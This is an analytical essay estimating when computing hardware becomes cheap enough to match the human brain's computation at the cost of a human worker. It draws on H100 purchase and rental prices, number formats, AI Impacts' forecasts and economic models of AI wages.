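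The price a buyer can pay for a machine also depends on how many hours it works. Employees in the US private sector work an average of 34.4 hours a week, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026), while a machine can run for 168. A machine that works only as long as one employee is worth about $265,000, but one with enough work to fill all 168 hours does the work of nearly five average employees and is worth up to $1.3 million. Continuous use is a reasonable assumption for chips in a data centre, which can switch between customers in different time zones, but less so for a computer inside a robot that serves a single shop.

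Counting every hour also assumes that an artificial brain needs no equivalent of sleep. A human brain keeps running outside working hours, and some of that activity, such as strengthening memories during sleep, probably helps with the job. An employer pays about $1,700 for an average week's work, or about $10 for each hour the brain runs. If a machine needed the same proportion of time off, $10 an hour would be the fairer ceiling.

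Employees and machines both have supporting costs. The official labour figures leave out office space, recruitment and managers' time, and a machine needs electricity, technicians and people to check its work. If every hour of machine work required ten minutes of an average employee's attention, supervision would cost about $8 an hour, leaving about $41 of the $49 for the hardware and its upkeep.

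Finally, wages may change once machines compete for the same work. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models a long run in which AI can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, meaning what that computing could earn in another use. Human and machine costs would then converge however expensive the hardware was, so equal costs would not be evidence of hardware progress. A forecaster can avoid this problem by fixing the ceiling at wages from before the competition began, adjusted only for inflation.

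### Choosing a ceiling

For a first demonstration, the cost limit should be the most that a government or company would spend on one attempt. Villa and Moravec were already discussing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in 1998. Using the $1,000 ceiling instead would predict a $1 billion demonstration 24 years too late, even if prices fell tenfold every four years.

For a research project, the total budget matters as well as the hourly price. *On AI and Compute* discusses a milestone proposed by the researcher Ryan Carey: a project with enough computing to run a human brain for 18 years. If the algorithms were as good as the brain's, the resulting system might match an 18-year-old. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the project needs about 158,000 H100-hours at peak speed, which cost $430,000. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cost is $43 million, in the same range as the chip costs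 that Fattorini and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and Gemini. Both sums cover only one successful run. Research usually involves many failures, so trial and error is probably not yet practical for a project that can afford only one run.

If machines are to replace labour, the ceiling should be the full hourly cost of the workers they would replace. However, AI Impacts observes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, such as microscopes, which do something no person can. The first AI to match humans at everything would probably be far better than them at many things, so some buyers might pay more than the ceiling for it.

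These purposes are easy to confuse. The $43 million cost of a training run, for example, does not mean that each copy of the resulting AI is too expensive to employ. AI Impacts also considered how long it might take to get from a first demonstration to an affordable machine. Few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests that prices might need to fall only tenfold. That would take four years at the rate of decline AI Impacts used in 2015, and 10 to 16 years at the rate it used later. But an early AI could be unusually expensive, or much slower than a person, so AI Impacts concluded that it was hard to say anything useful about the delay.

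## Pricing the hardware

An analyst who has chosen a cost ceiling needs a hardware price to compare with it. One hour of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a convenient unit to price because that speed is Carlsmith's figure for the brain and roughly the peak speed of one H100 with 16-bit numbers. The hour can cost from 17 cents to more than $800, depending on what the analyst counts.

### From purchase price to rent

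Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and computing, estimates that buyers paid $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. That is about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, nearly four times the price-performance of the V100 in 2020. Spread over three years of continuous use, the purchase price is about $1 an hour.

Renting an H100 costs more. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour on 16 October 2026. EconoTimes does not name the index but says it covers "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips.

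Part of the difference is the server that an H100 needs, which includes ordinary processors, memory and links to other chips. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts the asking price of new servers at $40,555 per chip for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Spread over three years, that is $1.54 an hour. The chip draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA, so at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity adds at most 9 cents an hour. Even if the rest of the server and the cooling doubled the power use, the total would be only about $1.72 an hour.

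The remaining dollar has to cover the network between servers, the building, staff, interest, idle time and any profit. Interest may be a large share. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports interest costs of $846 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The same proportion of $2.74 is 63 cents. CoreWeave is expanding fast and presumably borrows for data centres that earn nothing yet, so a more settled company would spend a smaller share of its revenue on interest. CoreWeave made a net loss that quarter, so its customers' rent was not mostly profit.

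*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) includes idle time in the same calculation through the utilisation rate, the share of hours in which a chip does useful work. An owner who pays $1.72 for every hour, busy or idle, pays $2.74 for each useful hour if the chip is busy 63% of the time. Someone who would use the chip less than that would do better to rent by the hour. Staff, buildings and interest push the real break-even point higher.

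Three years may also be too short a working life for the server. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and that some new contracts ran to 2028. SemiAnalysis surveys the rental market, sells the data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from an active market, but it also sees prices that sellers don't publish. If the server lasts six years, its purchase price comes to 77 cents an hour instead of $1.54.

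### Number formats

Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, which need simpler circuits and less data movement. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers, but the second figure has an asterisk. According to the footnote in Manuals+'s *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a copy of the specifications for another version of the chip, starred speeds assume "sparsity", meaning that half the weights in a network are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the 16-bit speed halves to about 990 trillion FLOP/s, which rounds to the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of the reference GPU-hour. The 8-bit speed also halves, to 1,979 trillion.

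Reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 15 H100s at 32 bits, at about $41 an hour, but only half an H100 at 8 bits, at about $1.40 an hour. Published price-performance figures also depend on the number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and counts only the purchase price. By that convention, the H100 delivers 2.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, and hardware for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $390,000 instead of $26,000. Our World in Data notes that AI training usually uses shorter, faster formats.

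Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s do not determine which number format to use. AI Impacts estimates that a synapse stores at most 4.5 bits, which suggests that an 8-bit number could hold a synaptic weight. A neuron's running total probably needs more precision, since it sums thousands of small contributions. 32 bits therefore looks like more than most of the computation needs, and 16 bits is a fairly cautious choice.

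### Peak and achieved performance

The prices so far assume that chips run at peak speed. Epoch AI makes the same assumption, but warns that real performance can differ greatly depending on the software, the type of work, the network and the memory. If a program reaches 40% of peak, for example, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 2.5 H100s and costs $6.85 an hour.

The loss can be far larger. By NVIDIA's figures, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and using it once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip that used each weight only once per read would therefore perform 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 300 chips and costs $820 an hour.

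| Assumption | H100s needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Cost per hour at $2.74 each |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, peak speed | 0.5 | $1.40 |
| 16-bit numbers, peak speed | 1 | $2.74 |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak | 2.5 | $6.85 |
| 32-bit numbers, peak speed | 15 | $41 |
| 16-bit numbers, each weight used once per reading | 300 | $820 |

AI companies avoid the case in the last row by working on many pieces of text at once. The chip reads a weight and applies it to hundreds of pieces before reading the next. This works if many users share one model, but it would not work for a single artificial worker with its own weights, such as a simulation of a particular person's brain, unless that worker could also do hundreds of things in parallel. So the low price of AI computing depends partly on running many copies of the same program.

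### What a dollar of chips has bought since 2023

Epoch AI avoids choosing a number format by counting bit-operations. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. The 8-bit figure gives the same answer, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. At a price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar.

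Epoch AI then averages across the AI chips sold each quarter, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026. At that rate, performance per dollar grows tenfold in 5.8 years, slower than AI Impacts assumed in 2015 but faster than it assumed in 2017.

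The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Hopper to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. The H100's price-performance improved only because its price fell, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The three years of data contain one big step between generations. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling those twelve quarters, so it is little help in predicting the size or timing of the next step.

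Dividing bit-operations by 16 gives the correct 16-bit FLOP/s only if a chip's speed doubles every time the numbers get half as long. Assuming this holds, hardware at the end of 2025 provides about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, which puts the price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at $11,400, or 43 cents an hour over three years. The assumption fails for the H100 at 32 bits, where dividing its bit-operations by 32 gives over seven times the speed on the datasheet.

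Dividing bit-operations by 16 can instead overstate the 16-bit performance of newer chips, because they also have circuits for 4-bit numbers. Suppose a chip does 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4 bits and 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. Its peak is 24 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second, and dividing by 16 gives 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 50% more than it can do at 16 bits. If such chips make up more of the later sales, the 49% also overstates growth for anyone who needs 16 bits. The $11,400 is best read as a lower limit.

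Epoch AI's average also mixes two kinds of price. For NVIDIA's chips, it uses what customers pay, including NVIDIA's profit. Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips for themselves and their cloud customers, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturers. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, almost six times as many as the H100. Google therefore pays about $4,400 for chips that deliver 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 17 cents an hour. Outside customers pay more because Google adds its margin to the rent. The maker's cost better measures the resources a machine uses up, but an employer comparing a machine with a worker has to pay the market price.

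### The rise in rents during 2026

Rents fell steeply at first and then rose, unlike the trend in chips. Willison (2024) links to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the hosting company Featherless, in which the price of an H100-hour drops from $8 during a shortage to $2 by October 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, the price on one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026, even though the chip was by then a generation old. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for April.

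Prices kept rising into the autumn. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. In September, Gopal and Jayaprakash reported for Reuters that Nebius would charge 17% to 21% more for selected NVIDIA chips from 1 October, its second increase in three months. The H100's price would rise from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

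Sources disagree about how much rents rose over the whole year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures based on data from Ornn, a company that tracks rents. From these figures, Asianet Newsable reported a 35% rise for the H100 since January, while the Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reported 54%. The higher figure may be a comparison with a chip that loses value steadily over six years, because Asianet Newsable gives 9% to 143% as the range for that comparison, and iXBT gives the same two figures for the chips that rose least and most. Another iXBT article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), uses a different index, from Silicon Data, in which the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. A rise of between a third and a half seems a fair summary.

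The level of the price depends on who is renting, and how:

| Price of an H100-hour | Amount |
|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| Completed neocloud rentals, 16 October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |
| Median advertised price without a contract, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 |
| Nebius's list price without a contract, from 1 October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 |

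List prices are higher mainly because they apply to customers who can leave at any time. Nebius offers discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months, and the index of completed rentals weights bigger deals more heavily, which are probably cheaper per chip. According to SemiAnalysis, providers leave their posted prices unchanged for long periods and then adjust them in jumps, often after contract prices have moved. EconoTimes warns that the two October figures are not directly comparable, and its median advertised price comes from only 36 listings.

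No official price exists. The chief executive of Silicon Data says in a press release from CME Group (2026), an American exchange, that for years two companies could pay "wildly different prices" for the same capacity. She was announcing a product meant to fix this, but the prices in the table also differ widely. The completed-rental price of $2.74 suits a threshold best because somebody actually paid it. Using Nebius's list price instead would raise every calculated cost by 64%.

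### When demand sets the price

SemiAnalysis attributes the higher chip rents of 2026 mainly to demand for what AI programs can now do, especially writing software and carrying out long tasks by themselves. Customers who get back five or ten times what they spend on such tools will accept much higher prices before cutting back. Supply was also tight. Memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres.

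The threshold for human-level hardware changes with these rents. In October 2025, $100 bought 59 H100-hours on a one-year contract, so $100 an hour was enough to match any brain estimate up to about 5.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. By March 2026, $100 bought 43 hours, and the highest estimate it could match had fallen to 4.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Measured by rent, hardware had moved further from human cost even though the chips on sale were improving.

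Economists have worked out where this could lead. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI capital that can replace labour perfectly earns a rent equal to the wages of the labour it displaces:

rent of one machine = workers it displaces × wage

If one H100 could do the work of a person who costs $50 an hour, it would rent for $50 an hour, about 18 times the price in October 2026, however little it cost to make. That rent would only just meet a ceiling based on the person's cost. As companies added more machines, the rent would fall, but the wage would fall with it. In Restrepo's model, wages likewise converge to the value of the computing that could replace workers.

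The podcaster Dwarkesh argues in *why compute might get 10x more expensive* that if an H100 could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, ten times the reference price. One of his readers objected that this is the value of the work, not the price of the chip. An employer would pay up to $28.50 an hour if no other chip were available, but competing owners will accept less as long as they cover their costs.

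*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this competitive case. AI sells for what it costs to produce, and the workers it can replace have to accept wages that match. The wage again equals the price of AI, but here the wage adjusts. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also predicts that competition will hold down the return on chips, since anyone can rent similar ones, and that the lasting profit will go to the owner of the AI model. On that view, a customer might pay close to a human wage for the finished service while the hardware running it stayed cheap.

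The price of computing hardware depends heavily on how quickly manufacturers can make more chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of each unit of computing rises as worldwide investment grows, because the semiconductor supply chain takes time to expand. Dwarkesh estimates that the computing available to AI companies triples each year. He divides this into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from production capacity that used to serve other devices. He argues that the last factor will run out because AI will soon be using most of the advanced capacity. He expects computing to become cheap again eventually, once its supply can grow freely.

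So far, rents are much closer to the cost of the machine than to human wages. Buying and powering an H100 server costs about $1.72 an hour over three years, so scarcity can account for at most about a dollar of the $2.74 hourly rent. The shortage may not last. Rents fell from $8 to $2 by 2024 after an earlier shortage, and analysts at the research firm Bernstein, quoted in CNA's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally*, expect CoreWeave to be "among the first and hardest hit" when the current shortage eases.

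## Calculating when the threshold is crossed

A brain estimate, a cost ceiling and a hardware price are enough to tell whether hardware is human-level today. To work out when it crossed the threshold, or when it will, an analyst also needs to know how fast price-performance grows.

Let C be the price-performance of current hardware, H the price-performance that the threshold requires, and R the factor by which price-performance grows each year. After T years, a dollar buys C × Rᵀ operations per second. Hardware crosses the threshold when this equals H, so:

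T = log(H / C) / log(R)

For instance, if hardware has to become 100 times better and improves tenfold every four years, it will cross the threshold in eight years. If C is already larger than H, T is negative, which means hardware has already crossed the threshold.

### The 2017 calculation

In 2017, AI Impacts used a range for each input to the formula. H ran from 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. This range follows from its communication-based brain estimate and the $100 ceiling. C ran from 0.3 × 10⁹ to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, and R from 1.16 to 1.78.

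The range for C spans a factor of 100, even though it covers machines on sale in the same year. In AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), which it updated in 2017, the cheapest graphics chips cost 3 cents per billion FLOP/s, but that price assumes their theoretical speed, which could overstate their real speed by up to ten times. Supercomputers cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts' own research two years earlier had found about the same price for graphics chips. It did not believe that chips had become 10 to 100 times cheaper in two years, and attributed the discrepancy to "error and noise". Since it could not find the error, it kept $3 as the upper limit.

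The range for R covers two trends. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was becoming ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, whereas over the previous 25 years it had done so every four years. Growth of 16% a year is roughly tenfold in 16 years, and 78% a year is tenfold in four.

The earliest crossing combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the latest combines the highest H with the lowest C:

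earliest: log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) = −14 years

latest: log(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) = 41 years

Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, because slow growth puts more years between any two levels of price-performance. At the fast rate, the range shrinks to between 3.5 years before 2017 and 10.5 years after, which moves the latest date from about 2058 to about 2028 with no change to the brain estimate or the hardware price. AI Impacts also reported a 75-year trend of tenfold growth every eight years, which puts the latest date at about 2038.

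An analyst who thinks the threshold has already been crossed doesn't really need a growth rate, and can instead search recorded hardware prices for the first machine that met it.

### From ranges to probabilities

A crossing 41 years away requires the highest brain estimate, the most expensive hardware and the slowest growth together. That combination is unlikely, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input, which gave a range of −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of brain estimates gave −31 to 99 years. Weighting the narrow set at 60% and the wide set at 40%, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that hardware had already crossed the threshold, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer.

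AI Impacts doesn't say how much of each distribution its two ranges cover, but a simple assumption comes close to its final figures. Suppose each range covers the middle 90% of a bell curve:

| Brain estimates | Weight | Crossed by 2017 | Crossed 2018–2040 | Crossed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set | 60% | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Wide set | 40% | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Weighted average | | 29% | 44% | 27% |
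| AI Impacts' published figures | | 30% | 45% | 25% |

In this reconstruction, nearly all of the 25% chance of a crossing after 2040 comes from the wide set of brain estimates. That chance therefore depends mostly on how much weight AI Impacts gave the high estimates, and little on hardware. If AI Impacts had swapped the two weights, the chance would have been about 38%.

The 30% also depends on the shape of the distributions. Whether hardware has already crossed the threshold depends on H and C alone, since R affects only how long ago it happened. If every value in the published ranges for H and C is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, C exceeds H only 13% of the time. AI Impacts said it was not confident in its probabilities, and that caution seems justified.

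### The calculation with 2025 hardware

At its 2025 price of $26,000, the H100 delivers 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If H stays the same, the crossing falls between 5.6 years before the end of 2025 and 3.1 years after it:

earliest: log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 3.8 × 10¹⁰) / log(1.49) = −5.6 years

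latest: log(13 × 10¹⁰ / 3.8 × 10¹⁰) / log(1.49) = 3.1 years

The range is now 9 years wide instead of 55. All of the remaining width comes from the brain estimate, because C and R are single numbers here. The latest date would be 4.0 years after the end of 2025 if growth were 36% a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, and 2.4 years after if it were 66%, the high end.

The earliest date, mid-2020, is too late, because the V100 already delivered 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2020, 2.5 times the low end of H. The growth rate since 2023 evidently doesn't hold for earlier years.

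The latest date may also be too late, because the H100 was an old chip by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's data, it and the similar H200 made up only about 1% of spending on AI chips in that year's last quarter. Buyers got an average of up to 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, which would bring the latest crossing forward to about the end of 2026. Google's TPU v6e is already above the whole range for H at the price Google pays its manufacturers.

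These dates assume that the buyer pays only for chips. At the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour reported by EconoTimes, $100 an hour rents about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The top of AI Impacts' range for the brain is 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would cost about $930 an hour. If rents fell as fast as the price-performance of chips improves, that amount of computing would not cost $100 an hour until 2032, and rents rose during 2026.

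### What each brain estimate costs

The choice of brain estimate matters far more than any of these adjustments. In the table, the hourly costs are based on the reference GPU-hour, and the purchase prices cover only the H100 chips and assume they run at peak speed.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour at peak | Cost per hour at 40% of peak | Under $100 an hour? | Price of the chips | Under $1,000 to buy? |
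|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $0.03 | $0.07 | Yes | $260 | Yes |
| 3 × 10¹³ (Moravec, converted) | $0.08 | $0.21 | Yes | $790 | Yes, but not at 40% |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | $2.74 | $6.85 | Yes | $26,000 | No |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $27.40 | $68.50 | Yes | $260,000 | No |
| 10¹⁷ | $274 | $685 | No | $2.6 million | No |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom, lowest) | $2,740 | $6,850 | No | $26 million | No |
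| 10²¹ | $2.7 million | $6.9 million | No | $26 billion | No |
| 10²⁵ (Sandberg and Bostrom, highest) | $27 billion | $69 billion | No | $260 trillion | No |

Sandberg and Bostrom give figures for simulating a brain at increasing levels of detail. According to AI Impacts, participants in their workshop considered three of these levels most plausible. The table uses the figures for the least and most detailed of the three.

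If hardware runs at 40% of its peak speed, every estimate in the table stays on the same side of the $100 ceiling. The highest brain estimate that hardware can match for $100 an hour drops from 3.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and no estimate in the table falls between those two figures. Matching Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s still costs less than $100 an hour, but by a smaller margin.

If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, whether hardware has crossed the threshold depends on whether the user buys or rents it. The chips cost $2.6 million, almost exactly what AI Impacts would allow for a machine that replaces a $100-an-hour person for three years. Renting costs $274 an hour, well above $100, because the price also covers servers, buildings, interest and the owner's profit. An analyst who leaves those costs out will conclude that the hardware has just become human-level.

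If the whole machine can cost no more than $1,000, it falls short of nearly every estimate of the brain's computation. That sum buys 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at peak, or about a twenty-sixth of an H100. This is enough for Moravec's estimate if his instructions convert to FLOP at the rate Grace used, but not if each instruction counts as one FLOP or the chip reaches only 40% of its peak. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023, but at the end of 2025 the H100s needed for that speed cost 260 times as much.

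Carlsmith's probabilities help show which rows deserve the most weight. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, and in his summary for Open Philanthropy he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. If he is right, enough hardware probably rents for $2.74 an hour or less, but there is a small chance that it costs more than $2.7 million an hour. He cautions that he is not a neuroscientist.

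### How the 2015 price forecast turned out

Grace made a similar list in April 2015, when computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100 an hour. She assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which makes a fall of about 750-fold by October 2026:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour, April 2015 | Forecast for October 2026 | Reference price, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.004 | $0.08 |
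| 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $1.30 | $27 |
| 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $130 | $2,740 |
| 10²² | $1 billion | $1.3 million | $27 million |
| 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $1.3 billion | $27 billion |

The price of computing fell about 36-fold, so it is around 20 times what she forecast. One of her dates was still about right. She expected hardware for Kurzweil's estimate to cost $100 an hour in about four years, and by 2020 enough V100 chips cost $38 an hour, with the cost spread over three years. Her next date, 2027 for an estimate of 10¹⁸, now looks unachievable because the price would have to fall another 27-fold within about a year.

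But this comparison is between a purchase price and a rental price. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) describes the 2015 figure as about $3 per billion FLOP/s for processors, excluding the rest of the computer and its electricity. On the same basis, the H100 cost 2.6 cents per billion FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The price fell about 114-fold in 10.7 years, compared with a forecast fall of about 470-fold. NVIDIA's newer GB300 delivers up to 2.3 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the H100 in Epoch AI's data, which would make the fall about 265-fold.

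Much of this fall comes from the switch to shorter numbers. AI Impacts took its 2015 speeds from LINPACK and DGEMM, two tests of matrix arithmetic that normally use 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the H100 a top speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The fall therefore splits into two factors:

7.7 (cheaper 64-bit arithmetic) × 15 (16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers) ≈ 114

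On a logarithmic scale, lower precision accounts for a little over half of the fall. Without it, the price fell at a rate of tenfold every 12 years, within the range of 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts found in 2017. Even the factor of 7.7 slightly overstates the fall, because it compares measured speeds from 2015 with a theoretical speed for the H100.

The gain from shorter numbers is real if the brain's work doesn't need 64-bit precision, which it probably doesn't, but it will be hard to repeat. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) explains that a chip has limited space, so transistors used for one number format are not available for another. It estimated that prices were falling tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every five years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step, which many AI programs rely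 on. AI Impacts suspected that 16-bit arithmetic was partly "catching up" as chip designers gave it more space. Once it has most of the space, prices can no longer fall for that reason. Designers can move to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, but the brain's computations may not tolerate such low precision everywhere.

The starting price is also uncertain. AI Impacts later found records suggesting that hardware had cost less than $1 per billion FLOP/s since 2008, and never resolved the conflict with its own figure of $3. If the true price in 2015 was $1, prices fell only about 38-fold at 16 bits and 2.6-fold at 64 bits. So prices fell more slowly than Grace assumed, but the exact difference is unknown.

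### Common faults in crossing dates

The date of the crossing depends heavily on the brain estimate used. Estimates from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s span 12 factors of ten, or about 70 years of growth at 49% a year. Grace wrote in 2015 that the crossing lay "somewhere in a half-century long haze", which describes the evidence better than a single year would. Some forecasters still give one date or verdict based on one estimate. In 2015, Tim Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. The post *comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes both the estimate and the conclusion. Even if the estimate is right, affordable hardware could still arrive before 2100. Hardware for 10²¹ FLOP/s costs 27,000 times the $100 ceiling. Its price would fall to the ceiling by about 2052 if performance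 per dollar grows 49% a year, or by about 2098 if it grows tenfold every 16 years.

Mixing units can cause errors just as large. Grace noticed that the formula she took from Sandberg and Bostrom for converting MIPS gives its result in FLOP/s as printed, but the accompanying graph shows that they meant millions of FLOP/s. Anyone who used it as printed would underestimate the brain's computing power by a factor of a million. If hardware improves tenfold every four years, that error would put the crossing 24 years too early.

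Number formats are easier to mismatch, because speeds in every format are given in FLOP/s. AI Impacts calculated C in 2017 from 32-bit and 64-bit speeds, but the H100's 3.8 × 10¹⁰ is a 16-bit figure. At 32 bits, the H100 delivers only 2.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, which is well inside the 2017 range, and the crossing moves to between 1 and 10 years after the end of 2025. Per 32-bit FLOP/s, the H100 costs about 13 times as much as the cheapest graphics chip of 2017, partly because buyers pay far more for data-centre chips than for gaming ones. Inflation can also cause a small mismatch. Epoch AI's 49% is in constant dollars, so an analyst who keeps the ceiling at $100 without adjusting for inflation should use its figure of 45% instead.

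A growth rate taken from a few years of data may not last. At the 6% a year that Epoch AI found up to mid-2024, price-performance would take 21 years to rise from the H100's level to the top of AI Impacts' range for H. At the yearly doubling that followed, it would take less than two. The date also depends on which market's prices are used. Sandberg and Bostrom asked when $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and by Grace's account they got 2019 from the trend in supercomputer prices and 2042 from the trend in retail prices. The 2019 date was too early, since $1 million bought only about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of H100s at the end of 2025.

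Recent rent increases can even make the formula place the crossing in the past. Besides the H100's 35% rise since January 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports rises of 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. If an analyst treats 35% as a yearly trend, R is 0.74 and its logarithm is negative. For a brain estimate of 10¹⁷, which costs $274 an hour, the formula then gives a crossing about three years ago, which implies that hardware was once cheap enough and has since become too expensive. But the same hardware was still too expensive in 2024, at $200 an hour, after the H100's rent had fallen to $2 an hour.

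## Telling human-level hardware from human-level software

Human-level hardware can replace a person only if it runs software that does the person's work. The cost of the work depends on both:

cost of a task = operations the software uses × price per operation

To compare a machine with a person, let h be the hourly cost of brain-equivalent hardware divided by the hourly cost of the person. Let s be the number of operations the software uses on a task divided by the number a brain uses, which is the brain estimate multiplied by the time a person takes. The machine costs no more than the person if

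h × s ≤ 1

What AI Impacts calls human-level software has an s of 1 or less for everything a human can do.

Suppose the person costs $100 an hour. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 at $2.74 an hour matches it, so h is 0.027 and s can be as high as 36, meaning the software can use 36 times as many operations as the brain and still break even. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching it costs $274 an hour, so h is 2.74 and the software must do the work with about 0.36 times the brain's operations. These limits are optimistic for the machine. Against an average American employee at about $49 an hour, with chips that reach 40% of their peak speed, the first limit falls from 36 to 7.

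If the brain estimate is a hundred times higher, h is a hundred times larger and the same program's s is a hundred times smaller, so their product does not change. For a task that a program can already do, an analyst can therefore ignore the brain estimate and look at what the program costs to run. The estimate is useful for tasks that no program can do yet, because nobody can measure how many operations the software would need.

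The value of s also differs enormously between tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers using a tiny fraction of the operations a brain needs. If a program can't do a task however long it runs, s has no finite value and cheaper hardware does not help. Most jobs include both kinds of task, so an employer whose software does nine tenths of a job cheaply still has to pay someone to do the rest.

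### Operations per token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter the model uses. A model that uses 49 billion parameters per token, somewhat more than DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion, needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from the time when the H100 was NVIDIA's newest AI chip, estimates that the leading models of that period used 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token.

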